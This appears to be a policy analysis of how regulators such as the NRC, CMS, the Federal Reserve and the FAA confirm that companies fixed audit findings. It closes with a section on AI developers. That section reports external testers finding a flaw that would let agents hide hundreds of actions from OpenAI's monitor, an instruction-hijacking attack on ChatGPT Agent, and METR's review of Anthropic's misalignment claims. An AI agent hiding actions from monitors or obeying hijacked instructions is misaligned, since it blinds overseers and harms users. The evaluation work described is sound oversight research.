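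These totals count faults that inspectors noticed during construction, many of them before the company had submitted a notice, so they don't measure how often the company certified an item wrongly. The closest thing to a sample re-check was another exercise, in which inspectors compared some of the notices with their supporting files to see whether the notices were accurate.

Unit 4 had far fewer findings, which could mean that Southern Nuclear had learned from building Unit 3. But the NRC also spent less time directly inspecting items there, about 10,200 hours compared with about 19,350 at Unit 3, according to the figures in Nist and Lopez-Santiago. Unit 4 received a little over half the hours but had less than a quarter of the findings that affected items. So fewer hours probably don't explain the whole difference, although inspectors may also have used their first hours at each unit on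 the items most likely to have problems.

The two most serious findings, both at Unit 3, came not from the planned sample but from a team the NRC sent in 2021 to investigate quality problems in the supports and pathways for safety-related electrical cables. Plants keep certain cables apart so that one fire or fault can't disable several systems. According to the NRC's basis document for Unit 3, the company had not maintained the required separation and had not promptly identified and corrected the problems. The NRC rated both findings "White", one level above Green.

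The NRC then applied a response it had set in advance. It sorts builders into five categories based on the findings against them, and oversight increases with each category. The two White findings moved Unit 3 into the second category, which required a supplemental inspection. Southern Nuclear concluded that project leaders had not fully applied the quality requirements for electrical work. In March 2022 the inspectors judged the company's "completed or planned" corrections sufficient and closed both findings.

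On 21 June 2022, three months after the closures, NRC inspectors recorded a new Green finding for failure to maintain cable separation. This doesn't prove that the closures were wrong, since the inspectors had accepted some corrections that were only planned, and the new fault may have had a different cause. But a regulator that closes findings partly on plans should expect some faults to come back, and the NRC was still inspecting the site when this one appeared.

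If new information materially changed the basis for an item the company had certified as complete, the company also had to send a further notice showing that the criterion was still met. Routine repairs didn't require a notice, but a significant design change or a serious error in the original notice did. Southern Nuclear had to send these notices for three items at Unit 3 and four at Unit 4. The resident inspector read the company's internal problem reports daily, which gave the NRC a separate way to find cases the company had not reported. Nothing similar happens when a plant changes a risk model after outsiders have closed its findings.

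Some problems started with the NRC's own records, because its inspection reports on a sample of the suppliers making reactor parts did not always make clear which items a fault affected. In 2018 the staff reviewed all the supplier inspection reports and identified 18 more findings that mattered to items in the licences. In one case, the NRC decided that the company did not have to amend its notices because the supplier had corrected the fault and the NRC had closed the finding. Checking only a sample of the reports would probably have missed several of the 18.

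The criteria were sometimes stricter than safety required. NRC staff identified a batch of containment coating with a density of 99.88 pounds per cubic foot, against a minimum of 100, and the company had to write an analysis justifying its use. Anyone counting wrong closures has to decide whether to include cases like this. If a regulator treats them the same as a missing cable barrier, its error rate will be a poor measure of safety.

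### Repeating the hospital survey

US hospitals provide a much better test of whether outside reviewers find what they should. To receive payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers older people, a hospital must meet conditions set by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). A state agency can inspect the hospital for CMS, or the hospital can pay a private accreditor whose programme CMS has approved. If the hospital passes the accreditor's review, CMS treats it as meeting the conditions, which CMS calls "deemed status". In fiscal year 2021, 82% of the hospitals in Medicare used a private accreditor, in most cases the Joint Commission.

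Accreditors call their inspections "surveys" and their findings "deficiencies." A "condition-level" deficiency is serious enough that the hospital fails a whole Medicare condition, while a "standard-level" deficiency concerns only part of one. If a hospital has a condition-level deficiency on its first survey, the accreditor must refuse accreditation until the hospital has corrected the problem and passed another survey. For standard-level deficiencies, an acceptable plan of correction is enough. CMS has found that accreditors sometimes assign too low a level, so a deficiency that should require a second survey can go without one.

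For decades CMS tested accreditors by having state surveyors carry out a second full survey within 60 days of the accreditor's, without knowing what the accreditor had found. If the state surveyors cited even one condition-level deficiency for which the accreditor had cited nothing comparable, CMS counted the accreditor's survey as a miss, however many other problems the accreditor had found. The disparity rate is the number of misses divided by the number of repeat surveys, including those where the state found nothing serious.

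CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) has the most recent figures. The COVID-19 pandemic stopped the repeat surveys in March 2020, so fiscal 2019 was the last full year:

| Type of provider | Repeat surveys | State found a serious deficiency | Accreditor missed one | Disparity rate | Misses as a share of surveys with a serious deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
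| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 75% |
| Small rural ("critical access") hospitals | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 86% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |

The last column is not part of CMS's measure, but it is more informative about the accreditors. When state surveyors found serious deficiencies, accreditors had missed at least one 88% of the time, at both hospitals and home health agencies. The disparity rate makes accreditors seem far better at surveying home health agencies because state surveyors found far fewer serious deficiencies there. CMS explains that most deficiencies have historically involved the physical environment, and that home health agencies have no physical environment condition because they treat patients at home.

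Timing alone seems unlikely to account for misses in 93 of the 107 surveys where the state found a serious deficiency. Accreditors can fairly object that a hospital could develop a fault after their survey, and state surveyors can be wrong too. But a hospital that has just been surveyed should be in better condition than usual, because it has a fresh list of things to fix. If it tidied up for the accreditor and then relaxed, the accreditor's survey gave a false picture, and CMS would want to know that. The measure was also lenient in that CMS gave the accreditor credit for a comparable deficiency at any level.

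The disparity rate doesn't measure whether accreditors clear deficiencies correctly. Suppose an accreditor cites a broken fire door, accepts the hospital's account of the repair, and clears the deficiency. State surveyors then find the door still broken. Because the accreditor cited the door, this doesn't count as a miss. Wrongly closed deficiencies therefore never raise the rate, even when state surveyors find them.

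### How much the hospital samples can support

In fiscal 2020, CMS completed 40 repeat surveys of hospitals before the pandemic stopped them. Accreditors had missed serious deficiencies in 18, so the disparity rate rose from 42% in 2019 to 45%. If the samples were random, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way for 2019 and about 15 for 2020, so the rise is well within sampling error. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because CMS chose the samples based on accreditors' schedules, state targets and its own budget, although it describes them as representative.

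Small samples give erratic disparity rates, which can be too low as easily as too high. CMS's report is wrong to warn that small samples may produce higher rates. Its example compares 12 misses in 77 surveys (16%) with 12 misses in 38 surveys (32%), but halving a random sample would also roughly halve the number of misses.

Rural health clinics are an example of the opposite error. Their rate for 2020 was 0%, based on eight repeat surveys in which the state found nothing serious. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could be as high as about 38%, or 31% by the exact calculation. CMS does not report a rate for an accreditor with fewer than five repeat surveys, but an accreditor that misses serious deficiencies in one survey out of ten still has a 59% chance of a perfect record over five.

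The samples were still large enough to establish the main result. With 42 misses in 99 hospital surveys, the true miss rate could not plausibly be low enough for most people to call it good. A modest sample can show that failures are common, although a regulator would need a large one to show that they are rare.

### From repeating surveys to observing them

CMS began looking for a replacement in March 2018. In a pilot programme, observers accompanied the accreditor's team and scored its knowledge, skill and methods instead of repeating the survey. CMS ran 30 of these visits in fiscal 2019 and paused the pilot that August to review it. A revised version started in October 2023 with a national contractor observing. From March 2020 until then, CMS neither repeated nor observed a sample of accreditors' surveys, although accreditors carried out more than 7,000 surveys in fiscal 2021 alone.

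In February 2024, CMS proposed new rules for accreditors that would have used both methods, with one disparity rate for outcomes and another for process. CMS received ten comments on this part of the proposal. Most commenters asked CMS to phase out or abandon the repeat surveys because they burdened hospitals and compared different points in time. The American Hospital Association (AHA) had also called for a move to direct observation.

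CMS agreed. Its final rule, *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), removes the repeat surveys and keeps only observation. CMS published the rule on 16 June 2026, and it takes effect a year later. CMS (2026) told state agencies and accreditors in a memo that a "process disparity rate" will replace the old rate. ACHC, one of the nine approved accreditors, says in its summary, *CMS Final Rule on Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026), that observation surveys are already in use.

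Other parts of the rule are stricter. Accreditors must adopt Medicare's conditions as their minimum standards, and CMS will limit the paid consulting they sell to the hospitals they accredit. CMS (2026) found that accreditors often sold this advice just before a survey. An accreditor with unacceptable scores under observation will have to submit a correction plan, which CMS will make public. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting* reports that the plan is due within ten business days.

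The pilot had practical problems. Observers and accreditors had to arrive together so that hospitals would not think they were undergoing two surveys, which meant telling the accreditor in advance. Accreditors often changed or cancelled dates within a day or two of the visit because of illness, weather or scheduling mistakes, and the government sometimes paid for the wasted travel. CMS wants the visits to be unannounced to accreditors as well, but concedes that it may need to be flexible.

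CMS worried that accreditors would send their best surveyors when they knew they were being observed. It concluded that they did not, because the same surveyors and teams seldom appeared twice. This is weak evidence, since a large accreditor could send different strong teams each time. As with closure reviews, comparing observed with unobserved surveys would be a better test. CMS already receives accreditors' survey results, so it could probably do this without extra visits.

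One accreditor complained instead that observers marked it down for not using the methods they personally preferred, even where CMS did not require them. CMS agreed that personal preference should play no part and pointed to its process for reconsidering scores. A repeat survey avoided this dispute because state surveyors judged the hospital and never saw how the accreditor worked.

Observation costs hospitals less than a repeat survey and can show why a team misses things, which a repeat survey cannot. But CMS is giving up its only blind comparison of accreditors with other surveyors, and the last results were bad. It could have kept a small random sample of repeat surveys alongside the observation visits. Even 50 hospitals a year would be enough to show whether a miss rate above 40% had fallen to 10%.

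The new method also doesn't check whether hospitals correct deficiencies. Observers leave when the survey ends, usually before the hospital has fixed anything. In the first pilot, accreditors sent CMS the hospitals' plans of correction along with their survey reports, but a plan describes only what a hospital intends to do.

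## Letting a company verify its own corrections

Some regulators let a company decide that it has fixed its own fault. This goes further than having hospitals send their accreditors a plan of correction, or having nuclear plants bring in outside reviewers to close findings on their risk models. NRC staff were wary of the idea in 2014, when the working group on risk models considered letting licensees close their own peer-review findings. But the NRC already handled the least serious violations at nuclear plants in much the same way, and in late 2025 the US Federal Reserve told its bank examiners to do something similar.

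### Violations that the NRC does not cite

When NRC inspectors find that a plant has broken a rule, they first rate how serious the violation is. Most violations get a colour, from Green (the least serious) through White and Yellow to Red. Those that don't suit the colour scheme, such as failing to report something the NRC needs to know, get a severity level from IV (the lowest) to I. For a serious violation, the NRC issues a notice of violation, and the company normally has to explain in writing why the violation happened, what it has done about it, and when it will fully comply again.

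For Green and Level IV violations, the NRC normally skips the notice and records a "non-cited violation", which needs no reply. As the agency's chairman, Wright, in *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*, approved a text that sets these conditions for a company whose corrective action program the NRC considers adequate:

- The company enters the violation in the program.
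- It complies again within a reasonable time, or shows evidence of its plans to do so.
- Nobody broke the rule wilfully, with some exceptions, such as a junior employee acting alone.
- A Level IV violation is not a repeat that a better correction would have prevented, unless the company found the repeat itself.

The last condition does not apply to Green violations. If a plant's repair fails and the same Green violation comes back, inspectors can leave it uncited again. Since inspectors rate most violations at operating reactors by colour, the rule against repeats seldom matters there.

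The revised policy took effect on 27 February 2026. None of the main changes that the NRC (2026) lists in its notice announcing the policy concerns non-cited violations.

A company without an accepted program gets the same treatment only for violations it identified itself. If an NRC inspector finds the violation first, the company normally receives a notice. The main benefit of an accepted program is therefore leniency for violations the company missed. That leniency makes sense if the NRC is crediting the company's ability to fix problems, but the inspector's finding also shows that the company did not notice this one.

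Under the NRC's *Power Reactor Inspection Reports*, the manual chapter on writing up inspections, inspectors enter the status of a Green violation that needs no reply as "Open/Closed". This opens and closes the finding on one line of the report, even if the company has only planned the repair. After that, the only working record is the entry in the company's program, and the company decides when to close it.

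### Inspecting the program

This arrangement depends on how well the program works, so the NRC inspects the program. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026) contains the NRC's current instructions, which took effect on 1 September 2026. During other routine inspections, inspectors spend 10 to 15% of their time checking whether the company notices, logs and corrects its problems. Twice a year, they read the company's records for trends. They also follow up at least seven individual issues in depth each year. Every three years, a team of generally two people assesses the program.

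Inspectors choose issues for in-depth review using risk information rather than at random. They draw on sources including the company's own audits, employee concerns, ageing equipment and past violations, and are supposed to look at some earlier findings and violations, cited or not, in each area of safety. Each review is meant to make sure that the company has "planned or implemented" a correction that suits the seriousness of the problem, so an issue can pass even an in-depth review before the company has finished fixing it.

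Under the instructions, inspectors consider reviewing entries the company has already dealt with for signs that it has got used to a fault, such as repeated decisions to use a part as it is or a relaxed acceptance limit. They are also told that a department that reports very few problems may have set its threshold too high.

The NRC has changed the balance of this work considerably. The earlier version, the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2023), took effect in January 2024. For a plant with one reactor, the two versions compare like this:

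| | From January 2024 | From September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In-depth reviews | At least 4 a year, about 71 hours | At least 7 a year, 90 to 110 hours |
| Trend reviews | 2 a year, about 20 hours | 2 a year, 20 to 24 hours |
| Team inspection | Every two years, about 250 hours | Every three years, 64 to 81 hours |

That cuts the yearly average by roughly a third, from about 216 hours to about 146, not counting the time inspectors spend on the subject during other inspections. All of the reduction comes from the team inspection, which falls from about 125 hours a year to about 24, while the in-depth reviews get more time. Obadina and Siwy, in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, quote the Commission's direction to hold the team inspection every three years, cut the team from four members to two, and look only at corrective action programs.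 Their slides compare this with a purely "reactive" inspection that had no regular hours, so the agency had evidently considered, or briefly adopted, having no scheduled team visit. The slides list 105 to 121 hours for the visit, but the NRC's *Change Notice 26-038* (2026) then cut it to a single week.

Inspectors will look at more individual repairs than before, which is an improvement. But the NRC leaves Green violations uncited because it trusts the company's program as a whole, and the team inspection was its main opportunity to judge whether that trust was justified. A two-person team with one week every three years has little time to challenge a company's view that its program is sound.

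Companies also get lighter treatment for more serious findings when they find the problems themselves. A White finding usually brings a supplemental inspection, like the one at Vogtle 3. Since May 2026, if the company identified the White finding, the NRC has instead followed it up during the yearly in-depth reviews. This presumably encourages companies to look for their own faults, but it also means the NRC checks those faults less thoroughly.

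### What the Federal Reserve told its examiners

Bank examiners call a fault that a bank must fix within a reasonable period a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), and a more urgent one a "matter requiring immediate attention" (MRIA). If the bank doesn't fix them, the Federal Reserve can take formal enforcement action. Examiners used to have several ways to confirm a fix, including doing a new examination and relying on internal audit, the department that checks the work of the bank's other departments. According to *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026), a report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, examiners could rely on internal audit if they considered it effective.

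On 29 October 2025, *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025) made this option the rule. It told examiners not to carry out "duplicative validations" of a bank's repairs unless they had rated its internal audit unsatisfactory. They were also to close a finding without waiting to see whether the repair lasted, then monitor the bank and hold it accountable if the problem came back.

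Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, replaced this text on 21 April 2026. Examiners may now do their own validation in three situations:

- Federal Reserve staff have determined that the bank's internal audit is ineffective or unsatisfactory.
- The bank has no internal audit function.
- Internal audit has not validated the repair.

In all other cases, examiners should assess internal audit's validation and rely on it if it is satisfactory. The April text is better than the October one because it makes examiners look at the particular validation, where the October text mentioned only the department's rating, and because it also covers banks with no internal audit. The inspector general's staff learned that in practice examiners read the package internal audit sends them and check that the review was complete and of good quality, but generally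 don't test the correction itself.

The memos argue for the change only briefly, mostly by calling the examiners' tests "duplicative" and giving a general instruction to concentrate on material financial risks and pay less attention to processes and documentation. When the Federal Reserve (2025) published the principles that November, it described them as a way to reduce duplication and streamline the remediation of findings. Michelle Bowman, the governor in charge of supervision, said the aim was to sharpen the focus of supervision, not to narrow it. In *Modernizing Supervision And Regulation*, a January speech to California bankers, she added that well-meant practices had drifted toward subjective, politicised or tangential issues.

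### Objections from inside the Federal Reserve

Michael Barr, a governor who had held Bowman's job before her, criticised the change the day the principles came out. In *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, Barr (2025) objected that banks would decide whether to lift a finding, and that examiners would no longer independently check whether the bank had done what the finding required or whether the fix would last. He called the change "a bad idea for bank prudential supervision" and noted that the Federal Reserve would not apply it to consumer protection. He also warned that the Board planned to cut its supervision staff by 30% by the end of 2026, while the other banking agencies were cutting theirs.

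Barr cited the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) as evidence. The FHFA supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy and guarantee home loans. It required the companies' internal auditors to validate corrections, and its examiners sometimes accepted the result without checking for themselves. In *FHFA Requires the Enterprises' Internal Audit Functions to Validate Remediation* (2018), the agency's inspector general complained that it gave examiners no guidance and set no preconditions for using this work.

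The precedent fits only in part. A companion report by the FHFA OIG (2018) describes how the companies submitted a package of their auditors' work and examiners then decided whether to close the finding. The Federal Reserve's current practice is close to this, but it requires a company's internal audit to be effective first. Barr was also speaking before the April update, under which examiners are to assess each validation.

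The more important question is how well the Federal Reserve knows which internal audit departments are effective. An official told the inspector general that examiners review them roughly once every three years. If a bank's internal audit department earns a good rating and then loses its best people, it could keep validating corrections for two years or more before the next review. The April text lets staff judge it ineffective in the meantime, but they would have to notice the decline from the packages, and a weak department can still write a well-organized report. The inspector general suggested more frequent reviews, and the Board is considering whether to change its guidance.

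Examiners may also find it harder to hold a bank accountable later if its repair fails. Guynn and Williams tell examiners to issue a new finding, or take stronger action, if a repair doesn't last. But they also set a higher standard for findings based on a threat to safety and soundness. Examiners must now determine that the fault has caused significant financial harm or, left alone, would create a significant probability of it. Suppose a bank repairs a weak control over its trading desk, its auditors confirm the repair, and the control lapses six months later. Examiners can issue a new finding only if the lapse meets the new standard, which the original finding may never have had to meet.

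In early 2026 the Federal Reserve began reviewing every outstanding MRA and MRIA to decide which to keep, close, downgrade to a non-binding observation or drop. According to Bloomberg's *Federal Reserve to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws*, staff would drop findings that did not fit the new focus on financial harm and expected to decide by the end of July. A fall in the number of open findings this year therefore won't show that banks have fixed more faults.

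Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* describes a different worry from Daniel Tarullo, a former governor who overhauled the Federal Reserve's bank supervision after the 2008 financial crisis. He thought examiners would learn that pushing banks harder leads to reprimands and lost promotions. If so, examiners who doubt an internal audit report will be slow to say so, and the exceptions in the April text will rarely be used. This is hard for outsiders to test because examination findings are confidential.

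The other main bank regulators, the OCC and FDIC, have not followed. Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Redefine "Unsafe Or Unsound Practices"* (2026), a law firm's summary of a rule the two agencies issued in August, still lists examiner validation as part of a matter requiring attention (MRA). The agencies did raise their own threshold for issuing an MRA.

### The case against checking twice

Checking every repair twice does cause delays. The Federal Reserve's inspector general looked at 15 findings at 13 large banks. Six of the findings came from "horizontal" reviews, which compare several banks on the same subject. Examiners closed five of those six only several months after the bank had sent its evidence, and the sixth after about six weeks. Banks have to wait for an answer whether or not the fix worked, and if it didn't, the problem may get worse in the meantime.

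However, the inspector general blamed most of the delay on scheduling, because examiners tended to leave their decision until the next annual horizontal review. Several groups of staff also had to agree before a horizontal finding could close. The examiners' own testing was not the main problem, so the Federal Reserve could have kept it and removed the scheduling delay by sharply restricting horizontal reviews, which the October 2025 memo also did. The inspector general chose the 15 findings by judgement, so they don't show how common the delays were.

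The nuclear industry has made a similar case about inspection. *NRC Staff Recommends Scaling Back Reactor Inspections* (Patel, 2019) reports the industry's complaint that direct inspection hours had grown by about 30% since 1999, even though plants had gained thousands of reactor-years of experience and learned from one another. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, wanted the NRC to cut routine inspection hours by 20%, and by at least 25% at the better plants. NRC staff counted planned hours instead and found an increase of a little over 10%, mainly due to security rules after the September 11 attacks. Jeff Baran, then an NRC commissioner, objected to cutting inspections to save money.

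An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists noted that sudden reactor shutdowns had risen from 39 in 2017 to 46 in 2018, and argued that this was the wrong time to reduce inspections. The rise is poor evidence for that, because a change of seven from one year to the next is ordinary if shutdowns happen at random at a steady rate. The article's other argument, that fewer inspections give the NRC less data for judging reactor safety, is sounder.

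Nobody in this debate seems to have measured how often a second check of a company's repairs gives a different result from the first, which would settle whether the second check is redundant. A regulator could find out cheaply by testing a random sample of repairs that the company's own auditors had approved. Medicare did something similar when it resurveyed hospitals that accreditors had inspected, and the results very often differed.

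### Who should choose what to inspect

In 2017, the nuclear industry proposed a larger change. The NRC was reviewing its engineering inspections, in which specialists examine a few pumps, valves, design changes or programmes in great detail, and its working group thought it could cover the same ground with 8 to 15% less effort. Industry representatives wanted plants to assess themselves instead and send the NRC the results, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary* (2017).

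The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, was the proposal's most detailed critic. David Lochbaum, who ran its nuclear safety project, had sat on the panel that monitored the trial of the NRC's current oversight system, as Lochbaum recalls in the group's letter to the NRC, *Nuclear Jenga* (2017). The main argument is in a second letter that month, *NRC's Engineering Inspections* (2017). Lochbaum argued that plant workers usually miss a fault because they sincerely believe that things are fine, so asking them to look again won't help much. Lochbaum did not accuse workers of hiding faults or of being less able than inspectors, and did not object to self-assessments in general.

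Lochbaum was also concerned about who picks the sample. An engineer choosing what to assess might skip problems already on a to-do list, to avoid extra paperwork, or problems inherited from a predecessor, to avoid blame. Inspectors have biases too, but theirs come from experience across the whole industry, whereas the engineer knows this plant's hidden problems. The same concern applies to internal audit at a bank, although there the examiners choose the finding and the auditors decide only how thoroughly to test the correction.

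The letter describes several cases from NRC reports. At Indian Point in New York, a pipe leak grew from an eighth of a gallon a minute in April 2016 to eight gallons in September, and workers dismissed the increase as "insignificant". By mid-October the leak had reached 20 gallons a minute and the room had several inches of water in it. The company's hazard review relied on a pump to prevent flooding, but NRC inspectors pointed out that the pump would have no power in an accident.

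In two other cases, plants closed problems too early. At Diablo Canyon in California, one reactor lost cooling to a transformer because of loose electrical connections. The plant wrote a work order to replace connections but closed it without doing the work. In June 2009, loose connections caused the same failure at the other reactor, and operators had to shut it down rapidly. At Fermi in Michigan, NRC inspectors found loose wood and traffic cones near the high-voltage switchyards, where strong winds could blow them into the equipment. Workers entered the problem in their corrective action program that day. Two months later, with high winds in the forecast, the inspectors returned and found an unattended cart full of small items.

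Lochbaum found these cases by searching NRC records for phrases like "latent condition", so, unsurprisingly, nearly all of them are faults that companies had missed. They don't show how many faults companies catch themselves, and Lochbaum acknowledges that the records can't be used to measure a trend. But inspectors at Fermi had to go back and check to learn that the problem had continued after it was logged.

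At a public meeting on the proposal, summarised by the NRC, the agency's staff also objected that giving up the inspections would make it harder to keep skilled inspectors who can respond when something goes wrong at a plant. They thought the industry was wrong to assume that the minor faults inspectors find would have stayed minor if nobody had found them.

One member of the public suggested using the review process for risk models as a template for the self-assessments. That would have made the proposal much stronger by adding outside reviewers and a written standard. In 2018, the NRC working group reported that it had considered self-assessments as one element of future inspections.

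In 2026 the NRC's Commission changed the main engineering team inspection, which takes 175 hours or more, from every year to every three years. Obadina and Siwy calculate that this frees about 117 hours a year per plant for higher-priority work. The industry did not get to inspect itself, but it got a larger cut in this inspection than the working group had planned in 2017, and nothing replaced the missing visits.

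### When the repairs were not ready

A 2013 inspection of Fort Calhoun, a nuclear plant in Nebraska, shows how far a company's view of its repairs can differ from the regulator's. The plant had been shut down since 2011, and the NRC had already issued a Yellow finding about its flood protection and a Red finding related to an electrical fire. Before the plant could restart, its owner, the Omaha Public Power District, had to complete a checklist set out in a formal NRC letter. Between January and June 2013, a team of 20 NRC staff inspected the items that were supposed to be ready.

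In its inspection report, *Fort Calhoun* (2013), the NRC told the company that it had dropped 36% of the planned inspection because many checklist items weren't fully ready. The inspection team closed five items, on safety culture, organisational effectiveness, quality assurance, human performance and licensing commitments. It judged some others inadequate for closure, and was particularly concerned that plant staff were often failing to evaluate and resolve the problems they were working on at the time.

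The inspectors also recorded 30 new Green findings. One concerned a detector meant to warn operators when ice might form on the plant's river water intake. It measured water at an unrepresentative temperature, so it would not have given the warning. The company had met a similar problem the winter before and had not corrected it in time. Another fault was that the company had never, since the plant first operated, made sure that its cooling pumps would work at the lowest river level in the design.

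The NRC left 29 of these violations uncited, as its policy allowed, and so relied on the plant's corrective action program to deal with them. But that program was on the restart checklist, and it wasn't one of the five items the team closed. The practical risk was small, because the reactor was shut down and inspectors were coming back. Still, the NRC was applying a policy that depends on trusting the plant's program, just after its own team had found good reasons not to.

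Fort Calhoun was one of the worst-performing plants in the country, so the 36% figure is weak evidence about an ordinary plant. But every month of shutdown was expensive, and the case shows what can happen when a company is under pressure to declare its work finished. The regulator was able to stop, drop part of the inspection and return later. Bank examiners who are not allowed to run their own tests of a bank's repairs would have to discover the same problem from the bank's paperwork.

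### Taking authority back from Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises selected Boeing employees to make some decisions on its behalf, such as issuing the airworthiness certificate that each new aeroplane needs before it can fly. This is delegated certification, not the closing of audit findings, but it also involves a company's staff deciding whether the company's work is good enough. The FAA has had to take some of this authority back.

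In November 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had killed 346 people, the FAA announced that only its own staff would issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aeroplanes. In 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults.

On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. Boeing workers had opened it at the factory so that others could repair damaged rivets nearby. Boeing's records showed the rivet damage but not the opening, so nobody inspected the panel after workers closed it. The repair therefore introduced a far more dangerous fault than the one it corrected.

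Boeing had delivered the aeroplane a few months earlier, so the FAA rather than Boeing had issued its certificate. The FAA's decision to take back the final signature had not helped, because the cabin's inside wall covers the bolts by the time an aeroplane is finished. An inspector would have had to watch workers close the panel in the factory.

The FAA then stopped Boeing from raising output of the 737 MAX above 38 a month and spent six weeks auditing Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that built the fuselage. *The New York Times* reported that Boeing had failed 33 of the 89 checks on its production. The FAA gave the company 90 days to write a plan, reviewed it at the end of May 2024, and kept the limit on output while it tracked six measures of Boeing's performance, including the hours spent on rework. After accepting the plan, the FAA waited for more than a year of results before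 it began to restore Boeing's authority.

In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations in the months around the accident. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who worked on the FAA's behalf to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could keep to its delivery schedule, even though the colleague had decided that the aeroplane did not meet the standards. Internal auditors at a bank can face the same pressure when a finding is holding up something the bank wants to do, and formal independence doesn't always protect them from it.

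Two weeks later, the FAA began to return some authority. From 29 September 2025, Boeing could again issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aeroplanes, with the company and the FAA taking alternate weeks. The FAA said this would let its inspectors spend more time watching production. One drawback of withdrawing trust, then, was that for almost six years inspectors had been signing for finished aeroplanes when they could have been in the factory, where they were more likely to catch a missing bolt. A regulator that stops relying on a company needs enough staff to take over the work, and the NRC and the Federal Reserve are both reducing the time their staff spend on it.

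Alternating weeks is also a good way to hand authority back. If the FAA records the faults that turn up later in aeroplanes from its own weeks and from Boeing's, it can see whether Boeing's staff are letting more through. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, since Boeing knows whose week it is and could hold back a doubtful aeroplane until its own week.

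## How findings about AI systems are raised and closed today

When an outside evaluator finds a fault at an AI company, the company usually decides for itself whether the fault is fixed. In July and August 2026, two researchers tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. One researcher came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their developers, and the other from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor.

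OpenAI later told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes. Even after loosening its rules, the Federal Reserve expects a bank's internal auditors to validate a repair and examiners to assess the auditors' work. Nobody has described a similar step for OpenAI's patches, though OpenAI may well have tested them thoroughly itself.

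### What AI evaluators measure against

Government testers also send their findings to the developer. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user. At first CAISI thought attackers could not use them. It then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent's instructions, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes "rapid feedback loops" for resolving such vulnerabilities. CAISI works with OpenAI under a voluntary agreement, so it acts here as a tester rather than a regulator.

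Security holes are the easiest AI findings to close because the tester can repeat the attack to check the fix. Many other findings are harder because no standard defines the fault. Nuclear peer reviewers write each finding against a numbered requirement, but AI evaluators mostly compare a developer's claims with the evidence for them.

OpenAI's September 2026 principles for outside assessors are built around "safety claims". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. A "safety case" combines several claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. The assessors judge whether the evidence holds up.

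A finding of this sort means that the evidence does not support the claim. The developer can respond by gathering better evidence, changing the system, or making a weaker claim. Making a weaker claim takes much less work and leaves the system unchanged. A closure record would have to show which of these the developer did.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a risk report in August 2026. Its section on misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July.

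*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that argument for METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They therefore checked a document, as NRC staff do when they read a builder's notice that a test has succeeded.

They thought Anthropic was probably right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its alignment training, which is meant to give a model the right aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the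 public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This agreement will not last as models improve. If risk is low because the models are weak, a stronger model removes that reason, even if nothing else at the company changes. A nuclear plant's risk model also goes out of date, but usually over years of small modifications, whereas an AI developer can replace the whole system within months.

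Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. It gave feedback on the draft, after which METR clarified some wording and improved part of its method without changing any conclusions. This exchange dealt with the text of the review rather than the faults it described. No public list appears to record what Anthropic did about each of METR's criticisms, and there appears to be no step at which someone would declare a criticism resolved. Anthropic could answer the criticisms in its next risk report, but it could also leave them out.

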